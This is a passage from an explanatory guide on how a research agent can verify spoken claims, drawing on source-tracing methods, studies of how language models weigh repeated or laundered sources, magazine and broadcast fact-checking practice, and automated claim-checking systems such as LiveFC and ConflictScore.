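2. Open the credited source and check that the figure is in it. Continue until a page explains how someone produced the figure, or credits nobody.
3. If a page credits nobody, search for the most unusual part of the claim ("2.9 watt-hours" works better than "ten times"), and only among earlier pages. Look at archived copies, which may name a source that the current page has dropped.
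4. At every link, check that the figure still measures the same thing. In the energy case, a cost in money became a quantity of electricity.
5. Group the sources by origin, and count the origins.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) defines two claims as independent only if each has at least one known, acceptable original source and they have none in common. Under this strict definition, two guests who cite nothing don't corroborate each other, even if no link between them turns up. This will exclude some real corroboration, but that seems the better mistake for an agent that would otherwise count repetition as corroboration.

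*Grading the Narrators* (2026) also requires that the chains behind two claims share no AI model family, which matters when the agent is reading machine-written summaries. The agent's own helpers have the same problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents with the same model, documents or tools may provide much less independent information than three messages suggest. For example, if three copies of a model check a figure against the same article, that amounts to roughly one check.

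Some claims cannot be traced to their origin. Ceros, a software company, found that the oldest archived copy of the Statistic Brain page, from February 2012, credited only "The Associated Press", with no title, author or date. The one study on the page covered web browsing and had nothing on past attention spans, and the site's owners could not be reached. An agent should therefore treat the origin as unknown. The attention-span figure could still be correct, but all the newspapers that repeated it together give it no more support than one anonymous web page.

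When the trail ends in another conversation, the agent should apply the first speaker's likelihood ratio once, however many people repeated the remark. If that speaker knew the fact firsthand, as a restaurant owner knows when their own restaurant closed, the conversation is the primary source. If the speaker was estimating, as Hennessy may have been, the agent has only an estimate, in his case from someone who could probably see Google's costs but not OpenAI's. If the speaker was passing on something they had read, the agent should record in its notes that it hasn't found the origin.

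### Whose facts win

Language models often respond to repetition itself. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, events and other entities. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The model had to choose between the two answers.

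The study first measured the probability of each answer with no sources named, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the probability moved. This change is the source preference, which excludes any tendency the model already had to favor one answer. Each pair appeared in both orders.

All the models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social-media users. Eleven of the 13 models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Most models seldom declined to answer, although they had the option and nothing in the tables could settle the question.

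The ranking isn't unreasonable as a default, but it would be wrong for a guest describing their own work. The larger problem is that it collapsed easily. The researchers set a government table against social-media users in three ways.

| What supported the other answer | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 points |
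| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social-media answer, but in the third they kept the government's answer. Adding a second user with no extra text barely affected the answers, while repeating the text from the same user affected them a great deal. This is nearly the opposite of how the two should count under the three-speaker calculation.

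Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the sources' credibility and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning worked better. They trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. They also trained it to keep its original answers when nothing was repeated. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the repetition effect by 79.2 percent (from 45.9 to 9.55 points) when a government source was compared with an unattributed table, and by 78.3 percent when it was compared with a social-media user. In the first comparison, the model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. However, learning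 to ignore repeated text doesn't teach a model to recognise when two sources are independent.

The setting also differs greatly from a research agent's work. The entities were invented, the models had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, and the evidence came in English-language tables. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would also have worked in such a simple setting.

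### Tests on newer models

Later studies suggest the effect varies a lot between models. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrased repeats also influence answers to yes-or-no questions, though larger models were generally steadier. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that repetition raised one model's truth ratings by nearly a full point but had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's.

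Metales and colleagues asked four models to judge claims about invented people, with only news reports as evidence. These are the shares of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

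With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected every true claim about invented people, and was less trusting than when given a single report. It seems to have treated "these are reprints" as a warning that the story was false. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues got better results by removing the copies before the models received them. This lowered the share of copied lies that the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points on average.

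The most informative test for research agents, from November, is *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), which gave twelve models sets of web pages about invented subjects. In one experiment, all the pages used the same neutral style and only the citations differed, leading back either to one shared origin or to two independent ones. The table shows how many answers out of 100 presented the claim as established, for eight of the models.

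| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the top three clearly used the citations, and Opus was so cautious that it withheld "established" from half the well-supported claims. Sonnet and Haiku had done very well in another part of the benchmark because they were reacting to how the original page read, and there the page was visibly weak, for example an anonymous post whose writer admitted to guessing.

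Some models detected the problem but did not account for it in their answers. When asked directly, GPT-4o identified the weak or circular sourcing in 97 of 100 cases. But when it answered from its own written summary of the pages, it called the claim established in 76 of 100 cases. Attaching its own verdict as a separate label reduced this to 3. The claim record described earlier should therefore include a field for the number of independent origins, and that field should be passed with the claim to whichever model writes the report.

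Jiao and colleagues showed the models which pages cited which and did not test them on pages with missing citations. Podcast guests rarely cite anything, so even GPT-5.5 might do much worse with transcripts.

### When agreement is evidence

Wide repetition supports a claim when the people repeating it were in a position to notice if it were false. Goldman pointed out in a 2001 paper on choosing between experts that followers who would believe whatever their leader says add no evidence beyond the leader's word, however many there are. A follower does add some evidence if they would have rejected some of the leader's false claims.

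Suppose the two other guests heard about the robots from the consultant, but both deal with the retailer's suppliers. Each would repeat the story with probability 0.9 if it is true, but only 0.6 if it is false, because their own contacts would sometimes contradict a false story. Each repetition has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The joint ratio is 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 6.75, which raises the probability to 0.63. It would be 0.43 if the two guests had merely copied the consultant, and 0.87 if all three had found out separately.

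Agreement between opponents is also some evidence for a claim, even when they use the same source. If the mayor and the challenger in the burglary example both accept the police count, at least one of them does so despite having a reason to attack it. Newsroom two-source rules depend on the sources being independent, and a scientific consensus likewise deserves more weight when separate groups have collected their own data than when review articles cite the same experiment.

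Agreement is most useful when it comes from people who used different methods. In February 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from chip specifications and the model's likely size that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 Wh. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average at 0.34 Wh in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Ritchie reports in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that Google published a figure of 0.24 Wh for a median text query to Gemini, and that the International Energy Agency now quotes OpenAI's and Google's figures.

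Both companies benefit from a low number, and Altman's post gave no method. But Epoch AI's estimate came before theirs and didn't depend on them, so these three figures are better evidence about a typical query in 2025 than the 53 articles. They don't prove that 3 Wh was wrong for early 2023, since chips and models have become more efficient. Epoch AI thinks the older estimate was too high even then, mostly because that estimate was based on answers of about 1,500 words. Epoch AI's later overview gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it doesn't contradict the 0.3 Wh figure.

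## How journalists verify what people say

Journalists have to decide which spoken claims to repeat as fact, and they have a big advantage over a research agent because they can phone people. Magazines, broadcasters and political fact-checkers each check claims in their own way.

### How a magazine checks a story

In the magazine method, someone other than the writer and editor confirms every factual statement before publication. The journalist Brooke Borel's *Fact-checking 101* describes roughly these steps.

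1. The writer hands over the story with a note of where each fact came from, plus the recordings, transcripts and documents.
2. The checker reads the whole story, then marks every fact, including the ones that seem obvious.
3. The checker contacts people early, because they take time to reply, and works on easier facts in the meantime.
4. The checker compares each fact with a primary source, such as an interview recording, an official transcript, a published study or an eyewitness, and ticks it off.
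5. The checker suggests changes, the editor accepts or rejects them, and the checker keeps a record of both.

In *We need fact-checkers more than ever. Here's how to work with one*, Cross recalls checking facts as an intern at the magazine SHAPE. She read facts to sources one at a time, out of context ("Your hair is brown"), and crossed each one out as the source confirmed it. Checking each fact separately makes it harder to approve a sentence just because most of it is right. Now a writer herself, she gives checkers a photo to support a detail such as a blue dress, and writes out her arithmetic in a footnote.

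Priorities for fact-checking include accusations, statistics, superlatives, summaries of studies and biographical details from interviews, according to a guide by Mariam Elba for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Checkers usually tell her that the most common errors occur when journalists write from memory, and most podcast guests also speak from memory. When a fact had weak sourcing, Elba and her fellow checkers at The Intercept asked whether they were confident it was true, whether their evidence would convince a sceptic, and whether they could imagine realistic counter-evidence that would force a correction.

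Elba says few newsrooms still employ full-time fact-checkers, and reporters often check their own stories. Book publishers don't employ checkers either, so Cross sold a mountain bike to pay for one. If a podcast guest's figure also appears in the guest's book, the agent has therefore probably found the same unchecked claim twice.

### Checking a quotation

To check a quotation using Borel's method, a checker plays the recording at the timestamp the writer has noted and compares the words with the transcript. The checker can also phone the speaker, but Borel advises against showing them the exact words, because speakers almost always try to change them. She also suggests reading out the quotation while calling it a paraphrase, but that is a small deception and an agent shouldn't copy it. Writers may remove an "um" and usually correct light grammatical slips, but they may not rearrange the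 wording or take it out of context.

The context of a quote includes the question the speaker was asked. PBS's *Accuracy*, part of the US public broadcaster's current standards, warns against quoting someone without correctly reflecting that question. A writer who turned the restaurant owner's "About that, yeah" into "Half of restaurants go under in a year" would be attributing the host's words to the owner.

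Checking whether a quotation is accurate and checking whether its claim is true require different sources. When a guest says that half of new firms fail in a year, the recording can confirm the wording, but the checker needs the Bureau of Labor Statistics table to test the claim. If the figure is wrong, the checker can't change the guest's words, so the editor has to cut the quotation or print the right figure next to it. An agent should likewise record the result for the wording separately from the result for the claim.

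A phone call can also help check the claim. Borel suggests turning each technical sentence into a question for the scientist, such as whether their research puts the Neanderthal share of European and Asian genomes at about 2 percent. This catches the writer's misunderstandings but not the scientist's own errors.

### Before and after a broadcast

PBS tells its producers that the accuracy of interviewees' assertions "should never be assumed", even if the interviewee is an expert, and particularly if an assertion is contentious. Producers should be able to name the source of every asserted fact and explain why it is reliable. PBS generally wants at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before a programme includes breaking news or controversial assertions. It also tells producers never to assume that generative AI output is accurate, so they should check an agent's report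 as they would a guest's remark.

Other organisations allow exceptions to the two-source rule. The Online News Association's *Accuracy* notes that newsrooms might accept a single source of unimpeachable accuracy. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says in *How we fact check* that it aims for at least two sources for a check's central claim, unless only one relevant source exists. That exception seems sensible, because if the question is how many establishments the Bureau counted, a second source would only be copying the first.

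The Online News Association also thinks that many reporters fail to ask the key question, "How do you know that?" It recommends reporting the answer along with the claim. A broadcaster can ask this while preparing an interview, and can hold a recorded programme until it has confirmed the answer. In a live interview, the host can only challenge a claim on the spot or correct it afterwards, as NPR did at the end of its rebroadcast of the Jim Banks interview.

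Broadcasters also misreport what other people have said. Ofcom's *BBC News at Six, BBC 1, 26 February 2021, 1800* concerns a report on evidence that Alex Salmond, a former first minister of Scotland, gave to a parliamentary committee. The BBC's reporter said Salmond thought his successor, Nicola Sturgeon, should resign. Salmond had accused her of breaking the ministerial code, but had not called for her resignation. The BBC acknowledged the mistake on its website and the reporter posted a clarification on Twitter, but viewers complained that there was no apology on air. An agent with only the programme's transcript would repeat the error. The committee's record of the hearing is the primary source for what Salmond said.

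### Asking the speaker for evidence

Political fact-checkers usually start checking a claim after the speaker has made it in public. FactCheck.org, a project of the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes its method in *Our Process*, last updated in December 2025.

1. Staff read transcripts of talk shows, speeches and hearings, looking for factual statements that seem wrong or misleading.
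2. They ask the speaker for supporting evidence.
3. If the evidence shows that the statement is accurate, they drop it and move on.
4. Otherwise they do their own research, using primary sources such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics for employment or official records for congressional votes, and consult experts where necessary.
5. They write up their findings with links to the sources. In most cases, four people who didn't work on the story review it before publication, including a fact-checker who goes through it word by word.

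*PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022) also starts with the speaker, because people seldom make up a claim entirely. It continues with earlier fact-checks, searches using several terms, databases that Google doesn't cover, experts and books. PolitiFact's writers also ask each expert whether anyone the expert respects might disagree, which is a good way to find the other side of a technical dispute.

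PolitiFact and FactCheck.org both put the burden of proof on the speaker. An agent needs to apply this principle carefully, because many speakers have never been asked for evidence. If a fact-checker asks a minister's office for evidence and it has none to offer, that is some reason to doubt the claim. If nobody has asked a podcast guest for evidence, the fact that the guest hasn't given any is not a similar reason for doubt.

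The final rating can also mislead an agent that reads nothing else. At PolitiFact, at least three editors decide the rating, and they judge a statement by the information available when the speaker made it. An old rating may therefore be fair to the speaker but out of date. A statement with several parts gets one overall rating, so an agent can't tell from "half true" which parts are accurate. Full Fact also checks the assumption behind a claim, because a correct figure can support a misleading point, as both burglary figures did in the earlier example.

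Because fact-checkers look for doubtful claims, their archives contain few true ones. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 8.0 percent of 118,112 claims in a collection of English-language fact-checks received a verdict of "true". By comparison, the chatbot Grok gave that verdict to 51.4 percent of the posts that users asked it to check. An archive is useful for looking up a particular claim, but a claim's absence from it is not evidence that the claim is true or false.

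### S-Town and the can of polyurethane

*S-Town* is a 2017 podcast about John B. McLemore, a clock restorer in Woodstock, Alabama. Its fact-checker, Ben Phelan, described his work in an interview with the American Press Institute. McLemore had died by the time Phelan joined, so Phelan, much like a research agent, had hours of recordings of a man he could not question.

Checking one small detail took days. The host, Brian Reed, had written in the script that McLemore's friend Tyler had "shellacked" a photograph onto a sculpture, and he asked Phelan to check the word. Phelan found no mention of shellac in the interview transcripts. He asked Tyler, naming several possible materials, and Tyler said it could have been shellac. Tyler was the only person who would know, but he was trying to remember a trivial detail from a year and a half earlier and might well have agreed to any of the materials.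 Phelan and Reed decided his answer wasn't good enough.

Phelan went back to the transcripts and found a passage in which Tyler described how he made the sculpture. Phelan had presumably missed it before because it didn't contain the word "shellac". But the passage was partly unintelligible and mentioned epoxy, lacquer and polyurethane. A carpenter friend offered to look at a photo. When Phelan opened the file to send it, he saw a can of polyurethane on the floor beside the sculpture, with a brush lying on top. He chose polyurethane, although he admits the can could have been empty.

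The harder question was whether mercury had affected McLemore's mind. Interviews and business receipts showed that he had gilded clocks for years using a process that vaporises mercury. The historical research on mercury poisoning was unreliable and there was little modern research, so Phelan looked for scientists and doctors who had seen the effects themselves, in places where small-scale miners use mercury to extract gold. They told him McLemore had almost certainly inhaled a lot of mercury. His behaviour fitted mercury poisoning, but none of them could diagnose him or show that mercury was the cause.

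The programme reported the exposure and the behaviour as facts and the link between them as plausible. That wording was careful, but many listeners will have taken the link as established once they heard the two facts together. Reed and the producer Julie Snyder had worried about this, and Reed partly addressed it by pointing out in the narration that many people who have never inhaled mercury vapour are depressed and anxious.

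For each fact, Phelan would find two independent sources, write them on the page and move on. He found that this paper trail kept him from repeatedly revisiting the same problem. He also preferred the phone to email, because people tend to give vague or incomplete answers in writing.

### The interpreter in Shenzhen

Five years before *S-Town*, Reed was the producer who checked a story by Mike Daisey for the radio programme This American Life. The story, broadcast in January 2012, was part of Daisey's stage monologue about visiting factories in China that made Apple products. That March, in the programme's *Retraction* (2012), the host, Ira Glass, told listeners that much of Daisey's account of the trip was untrue.

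The programme had checked some of the story carefully. Reed spoke to 13 people who knew about Apple or Chinese electronics manufacturing, and read reports by Apple and watchdog groups. Daisey's claims about Apple and its supplier Foxconn held up. But apart from Daisey, the main witness to the trip was the interpreter, whom the monologue calls Cathy. When the staff asked for her contact details, Daisey said her real name was Anna and her phone number no longer worked. They dropped the matter because the rest of the story had checked out.

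But the rest of the story was very weak evidence about the trip. Checking more facts about Apple would not have helped, because Daisey could have learned everything he said about working conditions from the news without meeting the workers he described.

Rob Schmitz, the China correspondent of another radio programme, Marketplace, became suspicious of details in Daisey's story, such as factory guards with guns and low-paid workers meeting at Starbucks. He searched Google for "Cathy and translator and Shenzhen", called the first number that came up, and reached her. She told him that the guards had no guns and that nobody they met had mentioned hexane, the chemical that Daisey said had poisoned workers. She remembered visiting three factories, while Daisey had told Glass they visited ten and now said five. Cathy was recalling events from nearly two years earlier without notes, but she had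 emails that supported some of her account. Daisey admitted that he had never met the poisoned workers.

Reed had emailed Daisey before the broadcast to ask where those workers were from. In the same email, he told Daisey that Apple had acknowledged hexane problems at Wintek and another supplier, but not at Foxconn. Daisey said Wintek. His answer matched Apple's report, but Reed had just told him what the report said. For sensitive material, Borel recommends open prompts such as "Tell me what happened the night of the accident", which don't suggest an answer. For the same reason, an agent that asks a second model to confirm a figure should leave the figure out of the question.

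Glass concluded that the programme should have killed the story when Daisey wouldn't put them in touch with the interpreter. This American Life has since removed the audio but kept the transcript online for reference. The transcript has a note about the retraction, but a search that returns only single passages could miss it.

### How often journalists get things wrong

People who appear in newspaper stories find a lot of mistakes in them. For *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (2012), Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl sent regional newspaper stories to the stories' sources and asked them to mark any errors. They compared the results with an earlier US study that used the same method.

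| | US | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Sources who replied | 68% | 50% |
| Stories with at least one factual error | 48% | 60% |
| Stories with a misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Stories with a wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% |
| Stories with wrong numbers | 12.9% | 12.4% |

The Italian figure was 52 percent, but only 15 percent of the Italian sources replied.

These rates depend on the sources' judgement, and earlier research found that sources and reporters often disagree about what counts as an error. If speakers want to improve their quotations as often as Borel thinks, some of the reported misquotations were probably accurate. But sources may also have missed errors about things they didn't know. The studies cover ordinary newspaper stories, so they don't show how many errors a magazine-style check would remove. Still, an agent that finds a quotation in a newspaper has good reason to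 look for the recording.

The lack of a published correction is very weak evidence that a story is accurate. Slate describes a study by Maier in which sources found errors in 1,220 stories, of which the newspapers corrected only 23. If about 98 percent of flawed stories never get a correction, an accurate story is only about 1.02 times as likely as a flawed one to have no correction.

Researchers have mostly tested fact-checkers by comparing their verdicts on the same claim, but fact-checkers rarely check the same claims. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected fact-checks from 39 organisations and found that only 2,977 of 113,762 distinct claims, or 2.6 percent, had verdicts from more than one organisation. It also summarises two smaller studies. In a 2018 comparison by Chloe Lim, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker agreed on 49 of 77 statements, and in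 a study of Brazil's 2022 election, fact-checkers agreed on 97 of 142. Lim found good agreement on obvious truths and falsehoods, but much less on statements in between.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. Their software found 749 Snopes claims that matched a PolitiFact claim, and the two organisations had given 521 of them (69.6 percent) the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

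| Reason for different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more rating categories | 98 |
| The checkers focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were not quite the same | 57 |
| Snopes checked earlier and found the claim unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Lee and colleagues therefore report only one real conflict in 749. This overstates agreement, because the 57 pairs of different claims don't test it. Without those pairs, the ratings matched in 521 of 692 cases, or 75 percent. The figure rises to 89 percent if differences caused by rating categories count as agreement. Differences in focus also matter to readers. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 percent pay rise "false", while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because members' office budgets had gone up. Both agreed that salaries hadn't changed, so an agent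 would learn more from the explanations than from the labels.

Agreement between fact-checkers doesn't prove they are right, since they often use the same documents and read each other's work. In one case, Snopes found a claim unproven, and PolitiFact cited the Snopes article three days later.

Experts who check claims separately can disagree a good deal. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, had expert evaluators verify claims, and their agreement score was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had accepted but an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60 percent of these, the AI was right or the claim was at least questionable. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Expert verdicts are good evidence, but an agent that finds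 a clear conflict with a primary document shouldn't assume that the expert is right.

### What an agent can copy

An agent can easily keep records like the magazine's. Elba describes journalists who put each factual statement in its own spreadsheet row, with columns for links, filenames and audio timecodes. An agent can do the same with its draft and add columns for the supporting passage, the date of the check and the result. It should fill in each row only after opening the source, because a link from a search result proves little. A row supported only by the speaker's word should stay visible until the report is finished. If This American Life had kept such a list for Daisey's story, it would have shown several sources for most of the statements about Apple but only one for those about his encounters.

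Primary documents also suit an agent, which can read a long statistical table or court ruling in seconds. An agent has more trouble replacing the phone calls journalists make and the material that was never put online.

| What a journalist can do | What an agent can do instead | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the speaker for evidence | Read the episode notes and the speaker's papers, slides and other interviews | A source the speaker has never named in public |
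| Call another witness | Look for the witness's own published account, or for emails and photos from the time | A witness who has published nothing, like Cathy |
| Ask an expert to interpret the evidence | Read recent reviews and published disagreements between experts | Whether a general finding applies to this case |
| Visit an archive or use a subscription database | Try archived web pages, library catalogues and official copies | Documents that exist only on paper or behind a paywall |

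For publications on a tight budget, Borel suggests relying less on people and more on official websites, and using several reliable secondary sources when primary ones aren't available in time. An agent can do the same, as long as the secondary sources have separate origins.

Some claims can't be checked online. An agent checking Daisey's story might have found Cathy's phone number as quickly as Schmitz did, but it couldn't have learned from any web page whether the guards had guns. At best, it could have given its user the number and a short list of open questions, and marked the encounters as supported only by Daisey's word. If a local court holds a document only on paper, the agent can name the court and the case so that somebody can ask the clerk.

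## Checking spoken claims against retrieved documents

An agent that can't contact the speaker has to check the claim against documents. Chun and colleagues describe four stages in most automated systems, which find the claims, retrieve evidence, compare the two and explain the verdict. A research agent also has to choose its search terms and weigh sources that disagree.

Suppose a transport consultant on a podcast says of a city, "They made the buses free in 2022, ridership doubled, and the city ended up saving money."

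### One statement, stage by stage

The agent first splits the sentence, since some parts may be true and others false. The consultant claims that the city stopped charging bus fares in 2022, that ridership doubled, and that the city saved money. The sentence also implies that free fares caused the doubling. Splitting tends to lose this fourth claim, because "ridership doubled" leaves out the cause. Listeners will probably remember the implied claim best, so the agent should check it too and mark it in the claim record as implied.

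Next, the agent writes its search queries. A good test for any query is whether it would match a page that refutes the claim as well as one that confirms it. "Annual bus ridership", with the city's name, passes this test. "Why did free buses double ridership?" fails because it presupposes the claim, and the search will mostly return pages that do the same.

*LiveFC* (Venktesh V and Setty, 2024) uses a language model to turn each claim into questions. Its prompt includes an example claim that a party suspended a politician for belonging to a rival party. The example questions are whether the party suspended the politician, and why. The "why" question sensibly leaves out the disputed reason, but it assumes that the suspension happened. A system should ask it only after confirming the suspension.

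The agent then fetches the full pages, because a search snippet may leave out a table's notes or date. Suppose it finds the transit agency's annual reports, which give 15.2 million bus boardings in 2019, 7.9 million in 2021 and 15.9 million in 2023. It also finds the city budget, which shows that free travel cost the city $6 million a year in lost fares and saved it $1 million on ticket machines and inspectors.

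The agent compares each claim with each passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers call this task natural language inference. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 cases in which a model's decision differed from the benchmark's label. In 28 of them the label was wrong or out of date, and in 11 the passage was inconsistent. One article on whether cats understand human emotions quoted experts on both sides and concluded that cats can't read minds. The model classified it as contradicting the claim, while the human label was "support". An agent could reasonably record that the article does both.

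After weighing the sources, the agent gives each claim its own verdict.

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The city stopped charging bus fares in 2022 | Supported | City budget |
| Ridership doubled | Supported, if the count starts in 2021 | Agency reports: 7.9 to 15.9 million |
| The city saved money | Contradicted | City budget: a net cost of $5 million a year |
| Free fares caused the doubling (implied) | Not enough evidence | Ridership was also recovering from the pandemic |

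Ridership in 2023 was only about 5 percent higher than in 2019, so most of the doubling could have happened without free fares. Figures from similar cities that kept charging fares would help settle this. The agent should also record whether it chose "not enough evidence" because it found nothing or because the evidence it found was inconclusive.

### Systems that check claim by claim

Early automated fact-checking systems worked on claims made by people. ClaimBuster, from 2017, for example, identified claims worth checking in political debates. Researchers later adapted claim-by-claim checking to grade text written by language models. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which breaks a text into atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information each) and calculates the share that a reference source supports. On biographies checked against Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored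 58 percent. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind built SAFE, which checks each fact with Google searches. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 facts. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76.

Liu and colleagues object that both methods treat the retrieved documents as a single body of evidence, so a claim can count as supported because one document backs it, even if another contradicts it. ConflictScore compares the claim with each document separately. If D⁺ documents support a claim and D⁻ contradict it, the claim is in conflict when both numbers are above zero, and D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻) measures how one-sided the conflict is. In the paper's worked example, an answer with six claims would get a perfect FActScore, although four of them were each supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Using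 this method, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether documents conflicted in 93.5 percent of 2,293 test items.

Comparing each claim with each document separately takes longer. An hour of conversation with 100 checkable claims and ten documents per claim requires 1,000 comparisons. Chun and colleagues mention a small checking model, MiniCheck, that comes close to GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. An agent could use a model like this for routine comparisons and a stronger one for the claims that matter.

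LiveFC fact-checks live audio. It transcribes the speech, labels the speakers, rewrites sentences so that they make sense alone, and selects the ones worth checking. It then searches Google, Bing, Wikipedia, a scholarly index and 280,000 earlier fact-checks, among other sources. A small trained model compares the claim with each piece of evidence, and the majority result becomes the verdict.

In the first US presidential debate of 2024, LiveFC found all 30 claims that PolitiFact had checked, though this is less impressive given that it identified 691 claims in total. Its verdicts on the 30 had a macro-F1 score of 83.9 out of 100. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each verdict, so a system can't score well by always giving the most common one.

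On the developers' own test data, LiveFC had a macro-F1 of 70.8 for its verdicts, compared with 63.0 for GPT-4. But the test set contained only 38 checkable claims, and the published scores imply that LiveFC got 28 right and GPT-4 got 24. A difference of four claims is weak evidence that LiveFC's small model is better, and current models are much better than that version of GPT-4.

LiveFC's only verdicts are "supported" and "refuted", so it has to choose one even when the evidence doesn't settle the claim. It disputed 375 of the 691 debate claims, and some of those may just have been hard to verify. The majority vote is also risky, because five articles repeating the consultant's claim that the city saved money would outvote the one budget that contradicts it.

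*PodChecker* (Irmetova, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool designed for podcasts. A user uploads an episode or links to the show's feed. A small version of Whisper transcribes the audio, GPT-5 mini extracts the claims, and Perplexity's search model Sonar labels each one true, false, misleading or partially true, or unverifiable. Sonar also receives up to five earlier claims as context. The researchers chose Sonar partly because the GPT and Gemini models they tried tended to invent web addresses.

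Irmetova and colleagues left measuring PodChecker's accuracy to future work, but the design has some visible weaknesses. The tool puts a star next to sources from sites that score at least 5 out of 6 for reliability, but a starred page might not support the label the tool gave the claim. The tool also displays the percentage of an episode's claims that got each label, which counts a wrong date the same as a dangerous medical claim.

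### Three ways to use a source's credibility

When documents disagree, an agent may favour the more credible source. It can remove weak sources before ranking the results, use credibility as a factor in the ranking, or show the model a description of each source along with the passage. All three methods depend on credibility ratings that may be disputed.

The ranking method uses the formula

score = relevance + β × credibility,

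where β sets how much relevance the agent will give up for credibility. Suppose the search for the city's bus ridership returns three documents.

| Document | Relevance | Credibility | Score, β = 0.2 | Score, β = 0.5 | Score, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post about the podcast episode | 0.90 | 0.2 | **0.94** | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Transit agency's annual report | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.88 | **1.15** | 5.20 |
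| National guide to transit statistics | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | **5.30** |

When β is below about 0.29, the blog post ranks first. When β is above 4, a highly credible guide that may not mention the city ranks first. The agency's report ranks first only for values in between, and the best range would differ for another query.

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (May 2025) compared all three methods on a dataset called CONFACT. Ge, Wu and colleagues started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims. The paper gives this as 17.8 percent, but the counts work out to 19.2 percent. In one example, the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency disagreed on whether the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French team over President Macron's remarks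 on Islamist terrorism.

The table gives accuracy and macro-F1 on the 611 claims for three open-weight models. The credibility ratings came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No source information** | | | |
| Direct answer | 71.4 / 66.1 | 78.4 / 46.0 | 77.6 / 70.8 |
| One answer per passage, majority wins | 79.9 / 46.0 | 79.7 / 45.9 | 79.5 / 45.8 |
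| Instruction to ignore misleading passages | 72.2 / 63.3 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 76.1 / 70.7 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 77.6 / 68.5 | 72.3 / 67.7 | 75.5 / 71.5 |
| **Weak sources removed** | 71.5 / 66.3 | 78.4 / 69.9 | 77.7 / 71.0 |
| **Credibility added to ranking** | | | |
| Graded score | 67.8 / 62.8 | 75.6 / 65.6 | 75.1 / 67.8 |
| Score of 0 or 1 | 68.1 / 63.6 | 74.3 / 64.6 | 74.5 / 67.7 |
| **Source described to the model** | | | |
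| Direct answer | 73.2 / 68.0 | 79.2 / 70.5 | 79.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 78.1 / 68.3 | 71.9 / 67.8 | 76.9 / 73.9 |
| Instruction to ignore unreliable sources | 74.5 / 64.6 | 80.0 / 70.1 | 73.7 / 69.0 |
| One answer per passage, then a final decision | 76.8 / 68.4 | 67.9 / 64.4 | 66.6 / 64.5 |

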